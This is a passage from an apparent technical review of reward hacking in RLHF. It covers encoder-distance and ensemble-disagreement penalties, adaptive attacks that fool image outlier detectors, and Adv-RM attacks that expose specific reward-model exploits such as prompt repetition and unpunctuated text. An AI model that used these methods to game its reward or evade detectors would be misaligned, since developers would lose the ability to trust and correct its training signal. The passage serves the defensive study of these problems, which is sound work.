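Rewarding closeness to reference answers can also lower quality because of the reference answers themselves. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, rewarded answers to general questions with BERTScore, which compares the token vectors of an answer and a reference. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average quality rating from GPT-4 fell from 3.21 to 2.47 out of 5. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the average rating from humans barely changed, from 3.21 to 3.23. When asked to categorize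 some AI technologies, the larger model tended to define each one instead.

Li and colleagues suggest that BERTScore gave too weak a training signal, since the reward changed little during the run. Two of their other results are also evidence against blaming the encoder. The small model's rating fell to 2.62 with a reward based on word overlap, and to 2.57 when the researchers fine-tuned it directly on the reference answers. Many of those answers were casual Reddit posts, and GPT-4 may have rated that style lower. A developer who builds a reference set from mediocre answers would face the same problem under a distance penalty.

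Some researchers report no exploitation. In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) trained a model to explain answers to Italian medical-school entrance questions. They added a reward for similarity between its explanation and a tutor's to the rewards for a correct answer, the right format and visible reasoning. In comparisons by three language-model judges, the model trained this way had the highest Elo rating, 1554, against 1467 for the baseline. The researchers warn that a model could still game the similarity reward, but they report no case of it. The separate reward for a correct answer may have helped, because a fluent explanation that led to the wrong choice lost a full point.

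Plashchinsky (2025), in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, rewarded GPT-2 models for similarity to a stronger model's answers and raised the reward on all five tasks. When the task was to turn positive sentences into negative ones, the policy's choices became almost deterministic soon after the reward jumped to about 0.4. Plashchinsky names generic, templated answers as a risk but did not measure whether the outputs got worse. Both papers add to the evidence that scores from a frozen encoder can train a policy, but they don't establish how often such training ends in exploitation.

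### Why a penalty is easier to satisfy than a target

Materzok's targets were often in rare parts of the space, some beyond the 99th percentile of the reference texts on an axis. Some combinations of coordinates were nearly impossible to reach. A policy under a distance penalty usually starts among the ordinary responses and only has to stay there, particularly if the reference set is the starting model's own output.

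The KL divergence gives one measure of the difference. Suppose the starting policy's responses fall in some region with probability p. The smallest KL at which a new policy can put all its responses there is

−log p.

If the region holds 99% of ordinary responses, this is 0.01 nats. If the starting policy reaches the region once in 10,000 attempts, it is 9.2 nats.

Rare regions are also harder to discover, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the policy already sometimes produces. If the unchanged starting policy gave eight responses to each of 10,000 prompts, an exploit with a probability of one in 1,000 per response would appear about 80 times, while one with a probability of one in a million would probably never appear. Typical-looking exploits that resemble common errors, such as a confident false claim, are likely to be frequent enough to reinforce.

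Under a penalty, a policy has to keep only one number low, the outlier score, whereas a policy aiming at a target in a space of 1,024 dimensions would have to control 1,024 coordinates. The number of dimensions therefore matters less than the comparison with Materzok's three axes might suggest. More dimensions still give an exploit more ways to stand out, especially under Mahalanobis distance. An exploit that moves the vector in a direction where ordinary responses hardly vary would still incur a large penalty, however common the exploit was.

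Group-based training can also cancel the penalty. The algorithm compares each answer's score only with the group's average, so if all the answers to a prompt are equally far from the reference set, subtracting the penalty changes none of the comparisons. A flattering but false answer that the reward model overrates then gains as much probability as it would without the penalty.

If they do differ, the policy may learn to offset the distance that an exploit adds. *Output-Space Search* suggests one way. Requests further along the first story axis, towards Qwen3's default style, produced more of the stock phrases that mark AI writing, although training never rewarded those phrases. The requested coordinate had a correlation of 0.57 with a measure of them. If a developer builds the reference set from the model's own answers, a policy might similarly offset an unusual claim by making the rest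 of the answer more formulaic.

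## Attacks on out-of-distribution detectors for images

A policy that exploits its reward model and offsets the distance the exploit adds from normal text in the encoder's embedding space would be doing what attackers already do to image classifiers. An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs that are unlike a model's training data. In an adaptive attack, the attacker searches for an input that fools both the classifier and the detector. Many researchers have run such attacks on images and measured how often they succeeded.

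### The attack as an optimization problem

A classifier gives each image x a probability p(t|x) for each label t. To get a chosen label while keeping the outlier score d low, an attacker can look for the altered image x′ that maximizes

log p(t|x′) − λ·d(x′),

subject to a limit on how x′ may differ from a starting image. Papers usually write this as minimizing the cross-entropy, −log p(t|x′), plus λ·d(x′), which is the same problem. With log p(t|x′) as the reward, it matches the penalized RLHF objective almost term by term.

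| Part of the problem | Attack on an image classifier | RLHF with an encoder-distance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| What the search changes | The pixels of one image | The weights of a policy that answers every prompt |
| What it raises | Log probability of the chosen label | Learned reward |
| What it keeps low | Outlier score, usually in the classifier's own features | Outlier score in a separate encoder's space |
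| Limit on change | Usually a maximum change to each pixel | KL penalty |
| Who adds the distance term | The attacker, to escape detection | The developer, to prevent exploits |

The last row matters most because the same term serves opposite purposes. Without the penalty, training resembles an attack by someone who does not know about the detector, and adding it makes training resemble an adaptive attack.

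In image attacks, though, every success is an error by the classifier, because the attacker chooses a wrong label or an unrecognizable image. A policy can also raise its reward by giving better answers. Image attacks can therefore show that a search can find inputs that fool both networks, but not how often training would produce such inputs instead of real improvements.

The distance term often barely reduces the reward an attacker can gain, and geometry may explain why. Let θ be the angle between the direction that raises the reward fastest and the direction that raises the distance fastest. A small step that leaves the distance unchanged can still raise the reward by sin θ times as much as the best unconstrained step of the same size. That is 87% as much at 60° and 17% at 10°. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so an attacker who controls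 thousands of pixel values should usually lose very little of the possible gain. The angle may be smaller if the reward and the distance depend on the same features, as they do in InfoRM.

### The Mahalanobis detector

The standard detector based on feature distance comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It takes the features h(x) of a trained classifier and computes a mean μ_c for each class and one covariance matrix Σ for all of them. The outlier score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

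d(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

The detector has two refinements. It first alters each image slightly in the direction that lowers the image's score, which makes ordinary images and outliers easier to separate. It also combines scores from several layers of the network, using learned weights.

One test used a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, with pictures of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) as outliers. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the ordinary photographs, the basic score rejected 54.5% of the house numbers and the full detector rejected 96.4%. ODIN, a leading method that relies on the classifier's confidence, rejected 86.6%. However, Lee and colleagues had tuned the full detector on a sample of the house numbers. When they tuned it on artificially altered photographs instead, it rejected 75.8%. A developer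 who doesn't know what exploits will look like would likewise have to tune a detector without real examples of them.

The detector also did well on adversarial images, which an attacker has altered to make the classifier err. Its AUROC was 0.958 against one of the strongest attacks of the time, but that attack targeted only the classifier.

In an appendix, Lee and colleagues also attacked the detector, with full access to it and the classifier, by generating images that minimized the Mahalanobis distance to a target class. The images looked like random noise, yet the classifier gave them the target label. The detector still separated them from real photographs better than rival methods did, and the researchers concluded that it was robust. But the detector first alters each image, which the researchers found very useful for catching the noise images, and the attack's objective left this step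 out. An attack that included this step might have done better.

### Starting from images that should be rejected

In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) altered outliers until a CIFAR-10 classifier confidently gave them a randomly chosen label. They tested ODIN and a detector whose classifier was trained to give low confidence to synthetic outliers. Each attack took 100 gradient steps and could change each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by at most 8 or 16. The table shows the share of altered outliers that each detector missed.

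| Starting images | ODIN, limit 8 | ODIN, limit 16 | Calibrated classifier, limit 8 | Calibrated classifier, limit 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| VOC12 photographs | 74.4% | 97.4% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Photographs from the web | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Random noise | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

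Before the attack, ODIN detected more than 78% of the outliers from each source. The calibrated classifier detected 83.5% of the photographs from ImageNet and 88.3% of those from VOC12.

Both detectors treat low confidence as the sign of an outlier, so an attack that makes the classifier confident also lowers the outlier score, without a separate distance term. An encoder-distance penalty does not have this flaw, because raising the learned reward does not automatically shorten the distance, so the ODIN results probably overstate how vulnerable the penalty is.

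The calibrated classifier held up better. Even attacks with no limit on how much they could change the image did not always evade it. Sehwag and colleagues suspect this is because its gradients gave the attacks little useful information. Reinforcement learning does not use those gradients, so it might not have the same difficulty.

The researchers also attacked a commercial content-moderation service run by Clarifai, which returned only scores for five categories. They estimated the gradient by slightly changing groups of pixels and recording how the scores changed. They got the service to assign each of 30 harmless images to all four objectionable categories, including "explicit" and "drugs", using about 3,000 queries on average. The experiment involved no outlier detector, but it shows that an attacker can succeed with only the scores.

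### Very small changes

In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) attacked detectors using ten gradient steps to change each pixel value by at most 1 on the 255-point scale, which is invisible to people. Averaged over six sets of outliers, the Mahalanobis detector for CIFAR-10 wrongly accepted 31.0% of outliers before the attack and 89.8% under it. For a classifier of traffic signs, the rate rose from 1.3% to 100%. These figures do not measure evasion alone, because the researchers also altered ordinary images to look like outliers, which forces a looser threshold.

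Another of their results is more relevant to exploits that look typical. When they used the same tiny changes to fool only the classifier, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.1% to 25.4%. The Mahalanobis detector flagged 7.1% of the altered images, barely above the 5% rate it was set to have on ordinary images. The classifier was usually wrong about images that were typical in its own feature space, even though the attack's objective didn't include the Mahalanobis distance. Lee and colleagues reported much better detection of adversarial images, but they trained their detector on examples of such images.

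*Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) found the same weakness in networks that identify AI-generated images. Mahalanobis distance, computed on the features of one such network, detected attacked images barely better than chance (AUROC 0.515). JPEG-compressed genuine photographs were almost always farther from the centre of the genuine class than the attacked images were. A penalty on that distance would therefore have discouraged harmless JPEG compression more than the attack.

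Detectors built on large pretrained networks are vulnerable too. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) shows that small changes to the pixels could move an image from confidently typical to confidently atypical, or the reverse, for detectors built on a pretrained Vision Transformer and on CLIP. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which corrects for how unusual an image is in general, made attacks harder when the ordinary images and the outliers were similar, but helped little when the outliers were house numbers. These detectors resemble a frozen general-purpose encoder more closely than the others do, but the attacks only had to change an outlier score, without also raising a separate reward.

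### Searching with colour and geometry

Pixel noise has no close equivalent in text, but the image changes in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) are more like changes of style. One search adjusted only an image's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Another rotated, moved, resized and slanted the image. A third used an image generator controlled by 64 numbers to produce new outliers. A house number is still a house number after all these changes, so a good detector should still reject it as an outlier to CIFAR-10.

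The searches used outlier scores but no gradients. Each one repeatedly proposed a small random change, kept it if the score fell, and sometimes kept it if the score rose, to avoid getting stuck. In the long run, this procedure visits a setting z with probability proportional to

exp(−d(z)/T),

where the constant T controls how strongly the search favours low scores. The best policy under a KL penalty has the same form, with T in place of β and −d as the reward. Yoon and colleagues ran 5,000 searches of 2,000 steps each against every detector and kept the lowest-scoring image from each search.

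The table gives the AUROC for separating house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs. The "pixel noise" column is for a search that also worked without gradients but made small changes to individual pixels.

| Detector | Unaltered | Pixel noise | Geometry | Colour | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance in a classifier's features | 0.993 | 0.581 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 |
| SSD: Mahalanobis distance in features learned without labels | 0.989 | 0.199 | 0.631 | 0.936 | 0.479 |
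| GOOD: trained for guaranteed resistance to small changes | 0.943 | 0.714 | 0.565 | 0.664 | 0.515 |
| ATOM: trained on difficult and adversarial outliers | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.616 |
| CSI: several scores in features learned without labels | 0.998 | 0.630 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |

Changing four colour settings reduced the Mahalanobis detector's performance from nearly perfect to slightly worse than guessing. The detector was especially likely to accept images tinted pink or cyan. With a detection score of 0.169, it usually rated the generated outliers as more typical than real CIFAR-10 photographs. A tint that works on many images resembles a stylistic habit that a policy could learn more closely than noise made for one image does.

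Detectors built in different ways had different weaknesses. CSI, for example, rejected many of the images that fooled a detector from another family, and vice versa. But images found by attacking other detectors often fooled the Mahalanobis detector too.

### Unrecognizable images that pass as typical

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, July 2026) tests an attack that resembles reward hacking more closely. The attack changes an image a great deal while the classifier keeps the original, correct label, whereas the usual attack changes an image very little to make the classifier give a wrong label. If we treat the label's probability as the learned reward and people's ability to recognize the object as true quality, the reward stays high while quality falls sharply.

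The attack repeats two steps, usually 60 times. It adjusts the pixels to make the original label more probable. Then, if the image is less than a required distance from the original, it increases the change to reach that distance. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 classifier gave every altered image its original label with nearly full confidence. Five people recognized 85% of the unaltered images, but only 9% at a distance of 12 and 8% at 16. There were only 12 to 23 judgements at each distance, but the drop is far too large to be chance.

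Detectors based on the classifier's confidence flagged none of these images. The Mahalanobis detector, with its threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary images, flagged all of them. It also flagged every image at a distance of 1, although people still recognized 88% of those images. It was responding to traces of the attack, not to whether the object was recognizable.

Borji then added the Mahalanobis distance to the attacker's loss, so that the attack minimized

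−log p(y|x′) + λ·d(x′),

where y is the original label. The images still had to lie about 12 from the originals. Borji tested the detector that the attack used and a second one fitted to separate data.

| λ | Original label kept | Flagged by the attacked detector | Flagged by the second detector | Flagged for low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
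| 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| 0.03 | 97% | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 0% | 0% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| 1 | 11% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

A weight of 0.001 on the distance cut detection from 100% to 0% while keeping every label. The classifier was already almost certain of the label, so very little cross-entropy was left to reduce, and even a small weight could make the distance the main target of the search.

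The result is limited as evidence about reward hacking in two ways. The five people judged only images made without the distance term. That term pulls an image's features back towards its class, which might also have made the object easier to recognize. We can't tell from the size of the change, since Borji warns that pixel distance is a poor guide to what people see. The second detector also used features from the same ResNet-18, so its failure shows that the attacker did not need the exact means and covariances, but not that a detector using a separate network would have failed too.

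Borji also tested other designs. The table gives the share of images that each one flagged. In the last two rows, λ was 0.01.

| Images | Mahalanobis, one covariance for all classes | Mahalanobis, one covariance per class | Mahalanobis, earlier layer | Cosine nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Attack without a distance term | 100% | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Attack on the first detector | 0% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
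| Attack on the first detector and the earlier layer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the detector on the earlier layer kept some ability to detect the first adaptive attack, and it lost that ability once the attack also targeted it. The nearest-neighbour detector flagged none of the attack images, because their features still pointed in nearly the same direction as those of training images. Cosine distance also failed to separate hacked responses from ordinary ones in the InfoRM work.

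The detector with one covariance per class did not resist the attack once its threshold was set on fresh data. Borji had first set the threshold on the same images used to estimate the detector's means and covariances. With that threshold, the detector flagged every attacked image at every λ, but it also flagged 77% of new ordinary images. A developer who fits a distance penalty should likewise check it on ordinary responses outside the reference set.

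The detector did worse when the classifier was a small Vision Transformer, the type of network closest to a sentence encoder. It flagged only 43% of the images when the attack had no distance term, and none when λ was 0.001. But the attack was more sensitive to λ, and kept only 66% of labels when λ was 0.02.

### When the distance term is too large

*TriScore* (October 2026) shows the same rise and fall with a newer detector. An attack counts as successful if it makes the classifier wrong and escapes detection, with the threshold again set at 5% false alarms. Without a distance term, attacks succeeded for 16.3% of images on the Swin-T network and 77.0% on ResNet-50. At the best λ for each of four networks, they succeeded for 86% to 99% of images. At λ = 4, they succeeded for at most 24%.

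A moderate distance term therefore made undetected errors more common, while a large one made them rarer. A large penalty in RLHF may not have the same effect. In Borji's experiment, the classifier computed its label from the same features as the distance, so a strong pull towards typical features could change the label. At λ = 1 the classifier kept the original label 11% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. A penalty in a separate encoder's space would not directly constrain the reward model's features in this way.

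### What robust training achieves and costs

The most direct defence is to train the detector on attacks. During training, Chen and colleagues' method, ALOE, finds the small change to each ordinary image that most increases the classifier's error, and the small change to each outlier that makes the classifier most confident. It then updates the network to reduce that error and that confidence. The table compares ALOE with training on unaltered outliers, using CIFAR-10 and a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images.

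| Largest change allowed, out of 255 | Outliers accepted after training on unaltered outliers | Outliers accepted after ALOE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 99.99% | 54.0% |
| 2 | 100% | 75.9% |
| 4 | 100% | 82.5% |

ALOE improved detection, but even the smallest attack got more than half of the outliers past it. Combining ALOE with ODIN lowered that figure to 41.6%. Under the smallest attack, ALOE accepted only 0.7% of outliers on traffic signs but 92.0% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

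Ordinary accuracy fell slightly on CIFAR-10, from 94.1% to 93.9%, and more on CIFAR-100, from 75.3% to 71.6%. Training against larger changes can reduce accuracy further. In experiments by Sehwag and colleagues, adversarial training with a limit of 8 reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 87.2%. Training also takes more compute, because each update requires a search. At ALOE's smallest limit, the search takes two gradient steps, which roughly triples the work.

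Robustness to one kind of attack often does not carry over to another. Sehwag and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to 22.9% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, but to 87.9% of attacked images that began as random noise. Adding 5,000 ImageNet pictures as examples of outliers cut the success rate of attacks that began as ImageNet images from 44.9% to 7.4%, and helped somewhat against attacks from other sources. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, GOOD's training against small pixel changes did little against rotation and resizing. CSI did well against changes of colour and geometry, probably because its training had included similar changes. Adversarial training did not help against Borji's attack, which still cut detection from 100% to 0% with λ = 0.001.

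This kind of training would be hard to transfer to a sentence encoder. Changing a pixel by one level never turns a cat into a truck, so a network can safely learn to ignore it. In text, changing one word can reverse an instruction, as in Frias's study-drug example. An encoder trained to ignore small edits would become worse at detecting such reversals. Robust training for text would need examples of both harmless and harmful edits, and the harmful ones would have to include exploits that the developer might not have thought of.

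### How a policy differs from an image attacker

Most image attackers follow gradients through the classifier and the detector, and can adjust thousands of pixel values by tiny amounts. A policy chooses among discrete tokens and learns from sampled scores. It cannot make a change as small as one level in a pixel, so the geometric argument that evasion requires almost no sacrifice applies only loosely. The image searches that used only scores suggest that lacking gradients makes evasion harder but not impossible, particularly when changing a few broad settings, such as hue, is enough to fool the detector. The semantic collisions described earlier show that a search over discrete text can also satisfy an encoder's measure of similarity, though that search used gradients.

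A policy has more freedom in other respects. Most of the attacks on images had to keep each pixel within a few intensity levels of the original, while a policy can rewrite an answer completely if the KL penalty allows it. The policy also starts from ordinary responses, whereas Sehwag and colleagues had to make an outlier pass as normal.

The greatest difference is that an attacker can search separately for each image, but a policy has one set of weights for all prompts. Suppose a training run makes 1,000 updates with 512 responses each, or 512,000 scores in total. A trick that works for only one prompt might receive eight of those scores. A turn of phrase that appears in 1% of responses would receive about 5,000, more than the number of queries an average attack on Clarifai needed. Training is therefore much more likely to find an exploit that works across many prompts, such as a confident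 tone, than the textual equivalent of pixel noise. Such an exploit could affect far more answers, but it would also be easier to notice in a large sample because it would appear more often.

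## Policies trained against disagreement between reward models

The image attacks search for one input at a time, but several groups have trained language models to maximize a learned reward minus a penalty for uncertainty, measured as disagreement among several reward models. This is the best-studied case of a policy optimized against an outlier score. The results also show what kind of exploit remains when such a penalty works.

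### Disagreement as an outlier score

Developers usually build an ensemble of reward models by training several on the same comparisons and changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the reward head and the order of the data. The models agree on responses like those in the comparisons because the data largely determine the scores. Their scores differ more on unfamiliar responses, which the data constrain less. The spread of the scores can therefore serve as an outlier score without an encoder or a reference set.

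Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores R₁ to R_k. One takes their mean R̄, and another takes the lowest score. The third subtracts a multiple of their variance from the mean:

R̄ − λ·(1/k)·Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)².

The table applies the rules to three invented responses, with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Scores from five members | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus variance penalty |
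|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good ordinary answer | 2.9, 3.1, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Exploit that one member overrates | 12, 1, 2, 3, 2 | 4.0 | 1.0 | −4.2 |
| Exploit that all members overrate | 3.9, 4.1, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 |

Taking the mean ranks both exploits above the good answer. The other two rules remove the exploit that depends on one member, but neither affects the exploit that all members overrate.

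Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula,

−β·log 𝔼[exp(−R/β)],

where the expectation is over the possible rewards for a response. A very large β gives the mean and a very small one gives the lowest score. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, the formula gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Hahami and colleagues point out that the penalty helps only if the variance tracks real uncertainty. With five members, the estimate of the variance typically has an error of about 71%.

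### Two experiments in which the penalty worked

Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of responses, and in some runs reversed a quarter of the labels to simulate disagreement among annotators. They trained five reward models on the labels, usually with 44 million parameters each, and optimized a policy with 1.4 billion parameters.

One method of optimization was best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses from the policy. With n as high as 12,500, neither the lowest-score rule nor the variance penalty led to overoptimization. Using the mean score did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the lowest-score rule and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing quality. With a single reward model, stopping it required a KL weight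 20 times larger, and the policy was much worse.

During PPO with noisy labels, the variance among ensemble members grew about 2.5 times when the policy was trained on their mean reward, but only about 20% when training included the variance penalty. The smaller increase is weak evidence on its own, as it was for IBL, because training directly rewarded low variance. The gold model's scores are better evidence because the policy never received them.

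Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, built an ensemble with fewer parameters. Its five reward models share one frozen network and differ only in their LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Adapters trained in the usual way were too similar. Their disagreement rose quickly early in policy training and then hardly differed between good responses and those of overoptimized policies. The researchers therefore added a term to the training loss that pushes the adapters' weights apart, and disagreement then rose gradually as optimization went on.

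In summarization runs by Zhai and colleagues, a policy with 1.3 billion parameters overoptimized the mean of the five scores. When they subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean, the gold model's score no longer fell, and they report that the penalty eliminated overoptimization. The penalized policy had a lower learned reward and a higher gold score than the unpenalized one, as expected if the penalty had removed false reward. The researchers warn that the penalty can be too conservative about good responses close to the training data.

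### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion with more varied ensembles. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. These were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

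Reward model ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. In best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries, the average win rate against the starting policy was 85.3% with the largest single reward models, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run, and 90% with one whose members came from different runs. In reinforcement learning, the score from a larger evaluation model sometimes fell while the training objective rose. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles from different pretraining runs. Judging with PaLM 2, which was not trained on the preference data, exposed more reward hacking than judging with the evaluation model.

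Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that the ensembles had failed to prevent. Lists appeared in about 8% of assistant replies in the preference data, but in roughly half of those from a policy trained on the ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and contained longer passages copied from the post. When the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The researchers argue that training moved the policy to responses on which all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way.

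This analysis used the mean of the reward models' scores, so it does not directly test a disagreement penalty. Such a penalty would not help with a habit that all the reward models overrate equally. They may not have fully agreed about lists, because only three of the five produced a policy with roughly 50% lists when used alone. A penalty might therefore have reduced that habit somewhat.

Lists are among the closest published matches to an exploit that looks normal. They are an ordinary kind of reply, and the ensemble rewards them. Whether a list lowers quality depends on the question, so the evidence for harm comes mainly from PaLM 2's overall judgements.

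Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the limit of an ensemble in two short formulas. Let the error of member j be c + uⱼ, where c is common to all J members and the uⱼ are independent, with equal variance. Then

variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

average disagreement = ((J − 1)/J)·Var(u).

If the shared error c and the independent error u each have variance 1, a single reward model has an error variance of 2. Averaging five models reduces this to 1.2, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 1.01. Disagreement depends only on u, so if Var(c) rose from 1 to 10, the ensemble would become far less accurate with no change in disagreement. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the rate at which averaging reward models from different training runs reduces reward hacking, but averaging cannot remove an error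 shared by every run.

The same formulas help reconcile the results of Zhai and colleagues with those of Eisenstein and colleagues. In Zhai and colleagues' summarization runs, the gold model both supplied the training labels and judged the results, so the labels had no bias relative to the judge. The remaining errors came from limited data and small networks, and many probably differed between ensemble members. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks, and any bias in those comparisons would affect every member. They also counted lists and measured length directly, which can reveal habits that a gold score would miss because the gold model overrates them too. A penalty can therefore stop the gold score from falling in one experiment while shared errors survive in another.

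Using models from different families does not guarantee different errors either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward for a solution was four language models' average confidence that it was right. Three were frozen models from other families, and the fourth was the model in training. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. The researchers did not penalize disagreement between the four models, and doing so might have delayed the decline.

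### An attack that seeks disagreement

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used disagreement as a goal instead of a penalty. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to write responses that a target reward model R₁ overrates, using a second reward model R₂ as a rough check on quality. After scaling both models' scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, they give a response the reward

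R₁(x,y) − λ·R₂(x,y), if R₁(x,y) > T(x).

The threshold T(x) is the average score the target gives the starting policy's responses to the prompt. A response that scores below T(x) always gets a lower reward than one that scores above it. The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so once a response passes the threshold, lowering R₂ increases the policy's reward far more than raising R₁ further. They kept only responses whose disagreement was more than 1.96 standard deviations above the starting policy's average.

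The first test of Adv-RM used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and target reward models with 8 billion. Under a strict criterion, an attack succeeded if the target scored the response above average and the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 test prompts. Ordinary reward training, continued for three times its best length, succeeded 1.3% of the time. Replacing words with synonyms (a method called TextFooler), rewriting the style, and borrowing answers from other prompts never succeeded.

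Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading public reward models. Here an attack succeeded if the target reward model scored the attacking response higher than the other response but the judge preferred the other one. The table gives success rates with human judges, who assessed 50 samples for each method.

| Target reward model | TextFooler | Continued ordinary training | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
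| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 19.6% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 13.2% | 23.6% | 83.0% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 17.9% | 17.7% | 78.9% |

Adv-RM had success rates of 71% to 99% when the language model DeepSeek-R1 was the judge. With Llama 405B as judge, the rates were similar for two of the target reward models but only 24% for the 70-billion-parameter one. The researchers suspect that the attacks can mislead these judges too.

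Each target reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave them to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the larger Nemotron model to text without punctuation. The attacks transferred weakly to the Skywork model and not at all between the two Nemotron models, so the errors were largely specific to each model.

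The attack's reward rises with disagreement, so the responses it finds score as strong outliers in the ensemble and do not demonstrate a typical-looking exploit. Some of them might still look ordinary to a sentence encoder, since a repeated prompt has the right topic and vocabulary, and removing punctuation leaves every word in place. Bukharin and colleagues did not measure encoder distances. Continued ordinary training produced subtler flaws, and the researchers describe many of the resulting responses as good apart from quirks such as excessive formatting.

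### Where disagreement predicts quality

Bukharin and colleagues also measured how well disagreement between two reward models predicts the gold score. The correlation was −0.05 on the starting policy's responses and −0.70 on Adv-RM's adversarial responses. In a linear fit, disagreement would therefore account for 0.25% of the variation in gold score among the starting policy's responses and 49% among the adversarial ones. Afrin and Shihab cite a similar 2022 finding by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error.

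This difference matters because a penalty moves the policy towards low disagreement. At first it removes responses with very high disagreement, which tend to be bad. Once the policy writes responses with ordinary levels of disagreement, reducing disagreement further has almost no relation to quality. The penalty then adds noise to the reward, and the policy is still rewarded for exploiting any errors the reward models share. Similarly, an encoder-distance penalty could help against gibberish but stop being useful once the policy writes fluent, relevant answers.

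The two correlations do not prove that disagreement means something different in the two regions, because a correlation shrinks when one quantity varies little. The same linear relationship, with the same noise, would produce both figures if disagreement varied about 20 times less among ordinary responses. The penalty would then push in the right direction everywhere but gain little in the ordinary region. The paper also uses one symbol for both the disagreement and R₁ − λR₂, so the researchers may have plotted either. The near-zero figure fits plain disagreement better, since R₂ was trained on the gold model's labels and should correlate with the gold scores.

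Neither set of responses came from a policy trained under the penalty. Such a policy might find responses that have low disagreement but are worse than ordinary ones, and developers could not detect them from the −0.05. Developers could make the same comparison for an encoder by correlating distance with human ratings, first on ordinary responses and then on responses from a penalized policy.

### Retraining on the attacks

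Adv-RM also uses its attacks to train a more robust reward model. Bukharin and colleagues pair each successful attack with an above-average response from the starting policy and label the attack as the worse of the two. They skip human labelling because the attacks succeed so often. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the preference data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Adding many more pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to one another.

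In the paper's results section, policies trained on the new reward models improved on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as in ordinary RLHF. The introduction gives the figure as three times as many steps without reward hacking. In these runs, which used human preference data, training was also more stable than with the mean of an ensemble or with the mean minus its standard deviation. In the runs with a gold model, policies' peak quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that quality declined later and less. The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

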